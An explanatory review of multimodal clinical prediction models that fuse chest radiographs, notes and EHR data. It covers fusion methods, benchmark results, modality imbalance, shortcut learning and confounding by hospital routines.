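# Multimodal clinical prediction from images, notes and vital signs: safety and explainability problems of fused models

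## What does a multimodal clinical model take in, and how does it combine it?

A multimodal clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates a patient's diagnosis or future course from more than one kind of data. Each kind of data is called a modality. Examples are chest radiographs, doctors' notes, and series of heart rates and blood tests. Fusion means combining several modalities into one prediction, usually a probability, such as a 70% chance of pneumonia. Researchers train the model by running it on past cases with known correct answers, called labels, and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit those labels.

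Fusion is clinically useful because an image alone often leaves the diagnosis open. Huang, Pareek and colleagues (2020), in *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning*, give the example of a shadow on the lung, which suggests pneumonia in a patient with fever and a raised white cell count but may be a collapsed area of lung, fluid or cancer in a patient without them. Tariq, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence models for radiology*, describe an image-only program in use at their institution that detects bleeding inside the skull. Several times a day, it alerts radiologists to patients who have just had surgery, in whom some blood is expected.

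The main example here is a model for acute respiratory failure, the sudden need for high-level breathing support. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2021) describe the model, which they built at the University of Michigan to identify three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). These causes need different treatments, and early tests often do not show which one is responsible.

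### From a patient's record to numbers

A digital radiograph is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Jabbour and colleagues reduced each image to 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 values. A neural network called an encoder then condenses the grid into a much shorter list of numbers, called a vector. Their encoder, DenseNet-121, is a convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image to detect local patterns such as edges and combines these into larger shapes in later layers. The team first trained it on two large public collections of radiographs to recognise findings that radiologists had named in their reports.

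Vital signs and laboratory values come from the electronic health record (EHR) as a table of timestamped measurements. *MedFuse* (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) used 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, sampled every two hours. With the categorical variables converted into columns of zeros and ones, each time step held 76 numbers. A recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and keeps a running summary, condensed the series into a vector of 256 numbers.

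Jabbour and colleagues used a simpler method, keeping only the most recent value of each variable. Their software divided each variable's range into five bands, so that a temperature of 37°C became a one in the matching band and zeros in the other four. A missing measurement became five zeros. This produced 326 yes-or-no features per patient. The method discards trends, so two patients with the same last oxygen reading get the same oxygen features even if one is improving and the other is getting worse.

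Notes need a text encoder, which splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector and adjusts that vector to the surrounding words. "Pneumonia" therefore gets a different vector when it appears in "no sign of pneumonia". The Michigan model doesn't use notes, but if it did, a text encoder would sit beside the image encoder and give the final layer one more vector to use. *Massively Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) uses this arrangement, with BioBERT (a language model for biomedical text) encoding the notes, a DenseNet encoding the radiographs, and laboratory values and vital signs as the third input.

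### Early, joint and late fusion

Huang and colleagues sort fusion methods by the stage at which the model combines the modalities. In the formulas below, I is the radiograph, T the notes and E the EHR data. The encoders are f₁, f₂ and f₃, g is the final part of the model, and p is the predicted probability. Square brackets mark lists of numbers joined end to end.

Early fusion joins the inputs, or features already extracted from them, before a single model trains on the result:

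p = g([f₁(I), E])

Here f₁ stays fixed and only g is trained. For the respiratory failure model, Jabbour and colleagues froze the image encoder after its first training, concatenated its output with the EHR features and trained only the layers after it. The encoder therefore cannot learn to pick out image features that would help when the blood tests are inconclusive. They acknowledge this limit, and judged that they had too few patients to retrain such a large network.

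In joint fusion the formula looks much the same, but the prediction error also flows back into the encoders:

p = g([f₁(I), f₂(T), f₃(E)]), where training adjusts g, f₁, f₂ and f₃ together

MedFuse is an early example of a model that combines radiographs and vital signs. Hayat and colleagues first trained the image and vital-signs encoders separately. They then converted the image vector to the same length as the vital-signs vector and fed the two, one after the other, into a small recurrent network that produced the prediction. Finally, they trained all the parts together. If a patient has no radiograph, the recurrent network receives only the vital-signs vector.

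Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and combines only their predictions:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, with weights that add up to 1

If the image model gives 0.9, the EHR model gives 0.5 and the weights are equal, the combined score is 0.7. A weighted average cannot give a shadow on the lung more weight when the patient has a fever, because the image score's weight is the same whatever the other scores are. However, late fusion needs less training data, and Huang and colleagues add that it still works when a modality is absent, but Tariq and colleagues list it as unable to handle missing data. The disagreement probably comes from the combining rule, since an average can skip an absent score but a trained second-stage model needs all of them.

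Huang and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found that none of the three kinds of fusion was consistently best. In one of them, on 140 patients at risk of multiple sclerosis, joint fusion reached an AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy, defined below) of 0.746 and late fusion 0.724, a gap too small to mean much in a group of that size. Joint fusion has nevertheless become the usual choice. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 studies of patient data collected over time. Of these, 49 used joint fusion, also called intermediate fusion, and 41 combined their vectors by joining them end to end. Only five studies used structured records, images and text together.

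### Cross-attention

Laying vectors end to end treats each modality as one block. Cross-attention works on smaller pieces and lets the content of one modality decide which parts of another to draw on. Suppose that the model has divided a radiograph into patches and a note into tokens, each with its own vector. From every token it computes a query, and from every patch a key and a value. It multiplies each query with each key to get a matching score, and divides by the square root of the vector length d to keep the scores in a workable range. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted sum of the patch values:

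Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For the token "effusion" (fluid around the lung), the attention weights might be 0.7 on a patch at the base of the lung and 0.3 spread over the other patches. The token's new vector then comes mostly from that patch. The model can also take queries from the image, and keys and values from the note.

*Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses a closely related method. It puts features from several X-ray views, the stated reason for the examination and the vital signs into one sequence. A transformer, a network built from attention layers, then computes weights among all of them. Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, also use transformers. Eight of the 53 studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed used attention for fusion. They point out that such models have many parameters, which is a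 drawback in medicine, where patient numbers are often small.

### What the respiratory failure model achieved

In the Michigan study, seventeen physicians shared the review of 1,618 patients' complete hospital records. They rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were to be a main cause of the patient's respiratory failure, and their averaged ratings became the labels. By these labels, 508 patients had pneumonia, 363 had heart failure and 137 had COPD, with some having more than one. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate. For pneumonia, Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This disagreement limits how precisely any model's accuracy can be measured against the labels.

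The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease, such as pneumonia, a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over the three diseases, the image model reached 0.78, the EHR model 0.77 and the combined model 0.82.

AUROC can make a model look better than it is when a disease is rare, so researchers often add AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC summarizes the share of flagged patients who have the disease as the model flags more patients. A random score would get an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of all patients with the disease, which was about 0.08 for COPD in the Michigan data. The image model got 0.43, the EHR model 0.39 and the combined model 0.59. Fusion gave a larger gain in AUPRC than in AUROC, but each test set held only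 about 27 COPD patients, and the combined model's AUPRC ranged from 0.42 to 0.74 across five random splits of the data.

Neither number measures calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 should turn out to have the disease. Halving all of a model's probabilities would not change its AUROC, but a doctor who relied on the halved values would underestimate every risk. Jabbour and colleagues checked calibration and found it fair. Most of the studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed did not report it.

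The team tested the model externally on 1,774 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They had no clinical notes from that hospital and could not repeat the chart review, so they built the labels from discharge codes and the drugs patients had received. They also relabelled the Michigan patients this way, so only the last two columns of the table are directly comparable.

| Model | Michigan, physician review | Michigan, codes and drugs | Boston, codes and drugs |
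|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| EHR | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Combined | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The combined model's performance held up on average, but its score fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for pneumonia and rose from 0.76 to 0.86 for COPD. The test was only partly external. The EHR half of the model had not seen data from the Boston hospital used for testing, but one of the two collections used to train the image encoder came from there. The team did remove the test patients from that collection.

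The choice of inputs mattered as much as the method of fusion. Label leakage occurs when the input contains information that was produced by the label or used to make it. For example, a model that receives the list of prescribed drugs can predict pneumonia from the antibiotics, which only repeats the doctor's own conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues left out medications and other treatment variables for this reason. They concede that some of the remaining variables may still indicate treatment, and two of the most influential ones, tidal volume and plateau pressure, are recorded only for patients on a ventilator.

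The model also used a shortcut, a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. When predicting heart failure, it relied on pacemakers visible in the radiograph. Many people with heart failure have a pacemaker, but the model may miss heart failure in patients without one and overestimate its probability in patients who have a pacemaker and some other illness.

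The pacemaker also illustrates faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the output. Suppose a program explains a heart failure prediction by pointing to an enlarged heart, when the pacemaker actually determined the score. The explanation is unfaithful, even though it is plausible and a cardiologist might accept it.

### The MIMIC datasets

The Boston patients came from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of datasets with names and other identifying details removed. It is the most used public source in this field, and 21 of the 53 studies in Pan and colleagues' review drew on it. All of its records come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the core dataset, which covers 364,627 people seen between 2008 and 2022, with 94,458 stays in intensive care.

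Images and text are in companion datasets that share patient numbers. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) contains 227,835 imaging studies from 65,379 patients. The notes dataset contains 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, according to PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC. This release does not include daily progress notes or nursing notes. Linking the datasets also changes which patients are in the sample, because the radiographs cover only emergency department patients from 2011 to 2016.

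The timing of these records is a problem because doctors write discharge summaries at the end of a stay, when the outcome is already known. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) feeds shortened discharge summaries into a model that predicts death in hospital, and sets the moment of prediction at discharge. The paper acknowledges that this design does not show how well the model would predict soon after admission. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) guards against the problem by using an older release, MIMIC-III, and including only notes from the first 48 hours, the same window as the vital signs.

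Images can raise the same problem. Hayat and colleagues tested how well MedFuse predicts death in hospital, using vital signs from the first 48 hours of intensive care. Among patients who had a radiograph, the fused model had a higher AUROC than a network with vital signs alone (0.865 versus 0.825) and a higher AUPRC (0.594 versus 0.500, where chance is about 0.15). But they paired each patient with the last radiograph of the intensive care stay, which may have been taken days after the first 48 hours. Some of the gain may therefore come from later information rather than from fusion.

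Recent work still depends on data from one hospital. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) lists its use of a single institution as a limitation, and *MMTA* (October 2026), a benchmark, takes its clinical records, notes and radiographs from MIMIC. Good results on held-out MIMIC patients show only that a model works for other patients at the same hospital, with the same equipment and the same habits of ordering tests and writing notes.

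### Why fusion complicates assurance

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fusion makes assurance harder because a model can reach a correct answer in more ways. Given a radiograph, notes and EHR data, it could base a prediction on any one of the three, any pair or all of them. It might correctly predict heart failure from fluid on the lungs, a pacemaker, the patient's age or a mention of heart failure in the notes. All four raise the AUROC, but only the fluid is a sign of what is wrong with the patient today. A model may also depend almost entirely on one modality.

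A fused model has to be tested as a whole, with the inputs it will actually receive, because separate tests of its parts don't show how well they work together. An image encoder may detect fluid on the lungs very well in its own tests, but the final layer can still give its output almost no weight. In joint fusion, the combined training also changes the encoder, so the earlier tests were run on a different version of it.

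## When does adding a modality improve prediction, and for which patients?

Adding a modality has to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra risk. The gain in the Michigan study came from only one fusion method and one clinical question. *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a much wider comparison with its benchmark, CareBench, which runs 14 fusion methods and three single-modality models on the same MIMIC patients.

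### How CareBench works

The team started from 73,181 intensive care stays and removed planned admissions, repeat stays, stays under 48 hours and faulty records. This left 26,947 stays, of which 7,149 had a chest radiograph taken from 24 hours before to 48 hours after admission to intensive care.

The three tasks are phenotyping, predicting death in hospital, and sorting the remaining length of stay into seven bands. Phenotyping means identifying which of 25 conditions a patient has, with diagnosis codes as the labels. Each model receives the latest radiograph taken before the prediction, which avoids the timing problem in the MedFuse study.

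The EHR data are hourly vital signs, urine output, level of consciousness, heart rhythm, oxygen supply and weight. Yin and colleagues dropped every variable that was missing more than 90% of the time, and glucose is the only blood test in the final list. The radiograph might add less to a fuller record.

The fusion methods range from concatenating two vectors to elaborate forms of cross-attention. Yin and colleagues call the simplest method "late fusion", but in this report's terms it is simple joint fusion, because it trains both encoders and the classifier together.

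### Gains when every patient has a radiograph

The table compares the best single-modality model with the best of the 14 fusion methods on each measure. Kappa here measures agreement between predicted and actual length of stay. The last two columns cover all 26,947 stays, most of which have no radiograph.

| Task and measure | Single, complete data | Fusion, complete data | Single, all stays | Fusion, all stays |
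|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotyping, AUPRC | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.488 |
| Phenotyping, AUROC | 0.724 | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Death in hospital, AUPRC | 0.451 | 0.481 | 0.504 | 0.511 |
| Death in hospital, AUROC | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.867 | 0.874 |
| Length of stay, kappa | 0.192 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.213 |

With complete data, adding a modality improves phenotyping slightly but fairly dependably. Ten of the 14 methods beat the best single modality on AUPRC. Simple joint fusion reached an AUPRC of 0.489 and achieved about three quarters of the best method's gain, so most of the benefit came from adding the radiograph rather than from using a more complex fusion method.

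For death in hospital, the choice of method mattered more. Only six methods beat the best EHR model's AUPRC of 0.451, and simple joint fusion scored lower, at 0.433. Yin and colleagues report that the gains for death and length of stay were often not statistically significant. The table also makes fusion look somewhat better than it is, because the best of 14 methods will score well partly by luck.

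Other studies confirm that the size of the gain depends on what the fused model is compared with. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compared MedFuse with a newer method, MedCertAIn. Adding radiographs raised MedFuse's AUROC from 0.760 to 0.819, but MedCertAIn's only from 0.825 to 0.835. MedCertAIn with EHR data alone therefore did slightly better than MedFuse with both modalities. Radiographs helped MedCertAIn more in selective prediction, where a model may decline the cases it is least sure of, raising its AUROC from 0.807 to 0.857.

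The fusion design can matter just as much. In *Prospective evaluation of multimodal respiratory failure prediction* (2026), an attention-based design reached an AUROC of 0.776, and a gated design, which learns how much of each modality to let through, reached 0.833. This difference of 0.057 is larger than any gain in the CareBench table.

### Which diseases gain

The phenotyping average covers 25 conditions, and results vary widely among them. The next table gives the AUPRC for eight of them, using the better of the two EHR models.

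| Condition | EHR alone | Radiograph alone | Simple joint fusion | Best of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction disorders | 0.508 | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.694 |
| Congestive heart failure | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| COPD | 0.310 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.406 |
| Liver disease | 0.329 | 0.334 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| Pneumonia | 0.470 | 0.412 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| Sepsis | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.556 | 0.576 |
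| Respiratory failure | 0.664 | 0.587 | 0.665 | 0.666 |
| Diabetes without complications | 0.388 | 0.269 | 0.366 | 0.385 |

Fusion helps most when each modality contains part of the evidence. In heart failure, a radiograph shows the enlarged heart and fluid on the lungs, while vital signs show how the patient is coping. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, appears mainly in vital signs and blood tests. For diabetes, no fusion method matched the EHR model, and simple joint fusion did clearly worse.

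The image model far outperformed the EHR models on conduction disorders, which are faults in the heart's electrical system, even though a radiograph cannot show electrical conduction. This is most likely because the model detects pacemakers, which doctors implant to treat these disorders, but Yin and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, one of the largest gains in the benchmark comes from recognising a treatment the patient has already received.

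### When most radiographs are missing

Across all 26,947 stays, the phenotyping gain falls from 0.023 to 0.009 and the AUPRC gain for death in hospital from 0.030 to 0.007. Part of the drop occurs because nearly three quarters of the patients have no radiograph and so cannot benefit from one. The two groups also differ in size and patient mix, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores.

Yin and colleagues argue that missing radiographs also harm training, because the image encoder gets useful examples from only a quarter of the stays. To separate this effect from differences between patients, they removed up to 80% of the radiographs, in steps, from the group with complete data. InfoReg and AUG, which balance learning between modalities, lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, which were designed for missing inputs.

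### Racial gaps

The team also compared phenotyping accuracy between racial groups, measuring the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. Every fusion method had a larger AUPRC gap than the EHR transformer. Four of them, including InfoReg, also had larger gaps in calibration error, the share of true cases detected and the share of false alarms. For nearly all models, the rate of missed disease varied more between groups than the rate of false alarms.

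AUPRC depends on how common a disease is, so groups with different disease rates can have different scores even if the model works equally well for both. But those rates were the same for every model tested, so they cannot by themselves explain why fusion widened the gap. Predictions may have improved for every group, but by different amounts. Because fusion can widen the gap, a hospital cannot assume that a more accurate fused model is also fairer.

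### Modality imbalance

Fusion often adds less than it could because of modality imbalance, the tendency of a fused model to learn mainly from one modality and leave the others underused. It arises from the way joint training works. Suppose that an EHR encoder produces one number, E, and an image encoder produces another, I. The final layer multiplies them by weights a and b:

p = σ(aE + bI)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a patient with the disease, the label y is 1. Each training step then changes the image weight by

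change in b = η(y − p)I

where η is the step size. The term y − p is the error that remains, and both modalities learn from the same error. If the EHR data have already reduced it, there is little left to train the image side.

In this example, the EHR signal is strong (E = 2) and the image signal is faint (I = 0.5). Both weights start at 0, and η = 1. The last column shows the image weight in a model trained on the image alone.

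| Training steps | Prediction, both modalities | Image weight, both modalities | Image weight, image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.92 |

After ten steps, the image weight is about a quarter of what it would have been without the EHR data. The encoder suffers too. If θ stands for its internal numbers and L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, the gradient that adjusts them is

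∂L/∂θ = (p − y) · b · ∂I/∂θ

so both a small error and a small b weaken it. With many patients the effect is milder, because those whose EHR data point the wrong way keep the error large. However, a big network can memorise such patients from their EHR data, and then the error disappears for them as well.

*What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?* (2019) showed that a network trained on several modalities can do worse than the best network trained on one. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, later proposed that this happens because such networks are greedy, meaning they come to rely on whichever modality they learn from fastest.

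Researchers measured how much each of a network's two branches relied on the other by cutting the exchange of information between them and recording the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the colour branch's accuracy fell by 63% without the depth information, while the depth branch's accuracy fell by 1% without the colour information.

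Another experiment by Wu and colleagues shows why imbalance is a safety problem. Each example contained a grey image and a coloured image of a handwritten digit. The colour almost determined the digit in training but predicted it poorly in testing. A network given only the grey images was 99% accurate, while one given both was 45% accurate because it had learned the easy colour signal. When they changed the training to speed up learning from the modality that the network learned more slowly, accuracy rose to 91%.

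Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved a related result for a simplified network that adds the outputs of two small encoders. They assumed that each modality is uninformative for some share of cases. For each class, one modality gets ahead early and the other encoder stays close to its random starting point. The final error is then roughly a weighted average of the two single-modality errors:

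error ≈ q₁μ₁ + q₂μ₂

Here μ is the share of cases in which a modality is uninformative, and q is its probability of winning. The modality with the stronger signal usually wins, but the weaker one sometimes does because of the random starting values. If two modalities are uninformative in 5% and 20% of cases, and the better one wins 80% of the time, the error is about 8%, compared with 5% from using the better one alone. The problem is milder in CareBench, where most fusion methods beat the best single modality at phenotyping.

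### How InfoReg and AUG counteract it

One way to restore balance is to slow down the modality that is ahead. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024) does this by shrinking that modality's gradients during training. InfoReg, which Huang, Wei and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adaptive Unimodal Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Acquisition*, intervenes only in the early phase, when the encoders are learning fastest. It recognises this phase by tracking the average squared size of each encoder's gradients. While that number is rising quickly, InfoReg adds a penalty to the loss of the leading modality:

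penalty = (α/2) · ‖w − w_previous‖²

The encoder's current weights are w, and w_previous are its weights at the end of the last pass through the data. The penalty discourages large changes, and α grows with the modality's lead.

The developers tested InfoReg on clips of actors expressing emotions, where sound is easier to learn from than video. The video encoder's accuracy on its own rose from 35% to 50%, and overall accuracy rose from 67% to 72%. Doubling the length of ordinary training left the video encoder's accuracy at 35%.

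AUG, the method in *Rethinking Multimodal Learning from the Perspective of Mitigating Classification Ability Disproportion* (Jiang, Huang and Yang, 2025), strengthens the weaker modality instead. It uses boosting, which adds small classifiers one at a time and trains each on what the earlier ones got wrong. If the existing classifiers give the correct answer a probability of 0.6, the next one may train towards the remaining 0.4. At regular intervals, AUG checks which modality gives the correct answers less probability and adds a classifier to it.

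On the same emotion clips, the video side ended up with ten classifiers and the sound side with one. Overall accuracy was 85%, compared with 65% for ordinary joint training. Using a larger video encoder reduced accuracy to 63%, so a lack of capacity was not the problem.

In CareBench, InfoReg and AUG had the best average ranks across the 25 conditions (4.6 and 4.8), ahead of simple joint fusion (6.0). Yin and colleagues conclude that correcting imbalance matters more than a sophisticated fusion design. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because InfoReg's phenotyping AUPRC was only 0.006 above simple joint fusion's, and the team tuned settings for InfoReg and AUG that simple joint fusion does not have. They also inferred the role of imbalance from these rankings, without measuring how much each model used the radiograph.

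### When strong clinical variables leave little to add

A modality can also add little when the model already has the same information from another source. Mendes, Pereira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. They predicted survival for 1,365 patients with lung cancer and 618 with kidney cancer, using clinical variables, images and transcriptomic data, which measure gene activity. Most of the images were microscope slides of tissue, since few patients with lung cancer had scans.

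The team then repeated the test without giving the model the tumour stage, a standard summary of how far a cancer has spread. The table gives the AUROC.

| Cohort | Clinical, with stage | All data, with stage | Clinical, stage hidden | All data, stage hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.716 | 0.760 | 0.582 | 0.712 |
| Kidney | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.630 | 0.747 |

When the cancer stage was available, adding the other modalities improved prediction modestly in lung cancer and worsened it in kidney cancer. When the stage was hidden, adding them raised the score by 0.130 in lung cancer and 0.117 in kidney cancer. The images and gene data recovered almost all of the performance lost by hiding the stage in lung cancer, but only about half in kidney cancer. The cohorts are small, and the kidney results with the stage hidden varied by seven or eight points between test splits. Mendes and colleagues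 also point out that doctors rarely lack all of the staging information at once.

The way the transformer received the clinical data also affected the results. The models in the table turned all clinical variables into one token and filled gaps with a placeholder value. In another version, each variable had its own token and the model ignored the tokens of missing variables. With the stage hidden, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for survivors and non-survivors) from 57% to 66% for lung patients with all data. With the stage available, however, it lowered the AUROC of the lung model with clinical data alone from 0.716 to 0.652. The combined model's AUROC fell less, from 0.760 to 0.722, so the gain from adding modalities rose to 0.07.

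### What an average gain conceals

A gain in average accuracy is the share of patients whom fusion helps minus the share whom it harms. Suppose adding a radiograph corrects 60 predictions in every 1,000 and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, the same as if it had corrected 20 and made none wrong, but 40 patients now have a wrong prediction because of the radiograph. CareBench reports results by disease and racial group, but not how many predictions changed in each direction. A hospital would need to know both those counts and whether the patients with new errors have something in common, such as a pacemaker or a poor-quality image.

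The average also depends on who gets a radiograph. Doctors often order one because they suspect a chest problem, so the 7,149 patients with complete data are not a random sample of intensive care patients. The measured gain comes from radiographs that doctors chose to take, and it may not hold if a hospital began taking radiographs of everyone else.

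## How do patient details and hospital routines become shortcuts?

Many clinical decisions, including the decision to take a radiograph, affect what a patient's record contains. Suppose an 80-year-old woman falls at home, cannot stand up and is taken to the emergency department at two in the morning. A doctor orders an urgent hip radiograph, and a technician takes it on the department's own scanner. Before anyone looks at the image, the record contains her age, the fall, the department, the urgency of the order, the scanner and the hour. All of these are more typical of people with a broken hip than of people who come to a clinic by appointment.

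Patient traits, such as age or a recent fall, and process variables, which describe how the hospital handled the patient, can both act as confounders. A confounder is associated with both an input and the outcome, so it can make the input look more informative than it is. For example, if the emergency department's scanner produces images with a distinctive contrast and most patients with fractures are scanned there, a model can predict fractures from the contrast without detecting any break in the bone.

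### The hip fracture study

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model can use patient details and hospital routines as shortcuts. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, taken of about 9,000 patients on 12 scanners. Software that classified the radiologists' written findings labeled about 3% of the radiographs as showing a fracture. A convolutional network, first trained on everyday photographs, turned each radiograph into 2,048 numbers. The team condensed these to ten and used them in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

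The researchers first tested what else their method for predicting fractures could predict from the image. It predicted all five patient traits and all 14 process variables better than chance. It identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and the manufacturer with 0.98. It also predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as it predicted the fracture (0.78).

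The team then predicted fractures from different combinations of inputs, using only variables known when the technician took the image.

| Inputs | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Process variables | 0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.91 |

Process variables alone predicted fractures much better than the image did, and adding the image to them did not improve prediction (p = 0.97). Adding the image to a model with both patient traits and process variables raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91. Some of that gain may come from how the team fitted the models, because the model without the image scored lower than process variables alone (0.89) despite using more information.

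### Case-control matching

An AUROC of 0.78 does not reveal whether the image model detected broken bones or only the circumstances in which people with broken bones have radiographs. The traces of those circumstances are spread through the pixels and are hard to erase. Badgeley and colleagues left the images alone and changed which patients were in the test. Their method, case-control matching, works as follows:

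1. Take all 207 test radiographs that show a fracture. These are the cases.
2. Choose the variables to balance, such as age and sex.
3. Measure how much each case differs from every radiograph without a fracture (the possible controls) on those variables.
4. Pair each case with the most similar control that is still unused.
5. Run the unchanged image model on the cases and their controls, and calculate the AUROC again.

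For the third step, the team used Gower's dissimilarity, which handles both numbers and categories. For a categorical variable, the score is 0 if two patients share the category and 1 if they don't. For a numerical variable, the score is the difference between the patients divided by the variable's range in the data. The dissimilarity is the average score over all variables. In an invented example, two women have both had a fall, their ages differ by eight years in a dataset where ages span 80 years, and they came through different departments. Over sex, fall, age and department, their dissimilarity is (0 + 0 + 0.1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.28.

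About half of the radiographs in the matched set show a fracture, and the balanced variables no longer help identify which ones. A model that detects broken bone should score about as well as it did before matching.

| Variables balanced | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (random controls) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits | 0.67 |
| All patient traits and process variables | 0.52 |

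The first row shows that using a smaller test set did not by itself reduce performance. With everything balanced, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Balancing only age and sex would not have revealed the problem. The drop to 0.67 may also reflect some hospital routine, because matching on symptoms happened to even out the fracture rates on the two main scanners.

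The image model was weak, which probably made it rely more on confounders. Its training data included only 572 radiographs with a fracture, and a fine fracture line could disappear at its input resolution of 299 by 299 pixels. The labels were also imprecise, because a fracture reported anywhere in an imaging study counted for every image in it. The research therefore shows that a model can reach 0.78 with little or no ability to detect the fracture, but not how common such models are.

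The same paper contains a counter-example, a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, Australia. When Badgeley and colleagues ran the matching test on it, its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. This model had twice as many training images, better labels and a higher fracture rate (12%). A separate network first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed much of the background, and the classifier then worked at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

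The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass. The New York model had also looked sound when only age and sex were balanced. However, even predictions from the New York process variables reached only 0.89, so it seems unlikely that a model could reach 0.99 from such variables without detecting fractures.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A model that picks up patient details from an image can mislead clinicians even if the details are true and medically relevant, because the clinicians know them too. The following numbers are invented. Before the radiograph, one patient in ten has a fracture, so the prior odds are 1:9. A recent fall has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that it is four times as common in patients with a fracture as in those without. A suspicious area on the image has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two are independent among patients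 with a fracture, and also among those without, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

odds = (1/9) × 4 × 3 = 12/9, so the probability is 12/21, or 57%

Now suppose that the image model has also picked up signs of the fall. Its score carries a ratio of 12 instead of 3. A clinician who takes the score for pure image evidence multiplies by 4 again:

odds = (1/9) × 12 × 4 = 48/9, so the probability is 48/57, or 84%

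For a patient who has not fallen, the same mistake pushes the probability too low.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a clinician with naive Bayes, a formula that treats every piece of evidence as independent. Combining the image score with patient traits this way gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a fused model that had learned how they overlap. With process variables included, the AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but AUROC does not measure calibration, which can be badly damaged when overlapping evidence is counted twice.

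If a model's prediction already reflects a patient's fall, a clinician who adjusts the prediction for the fall counts it twice. A fused model makes this mistake easier to avoid, because its developers can list the fall among its inputs. But the list does not cover anything else the image encoder has learned to infer from the images.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that the overlap in evidence does not matter if a program acts alone, since nobody counts the same evidence twice, but this holds only while the hospital's routines stay the same. In Badgeley's data, 4% of emergency patients had a fracture, a third of the rate in Adelaide. A model that learned in one city how much fracture risk to infer from the word "emergency" would misjudge the risk in the other.

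### Test orders as a record of suspicion

Laboratory data contain similar traces, because a result exists only if someone ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients of two Boston hospitals.

For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test on record was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests, and less likely to die for the other 22. The 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

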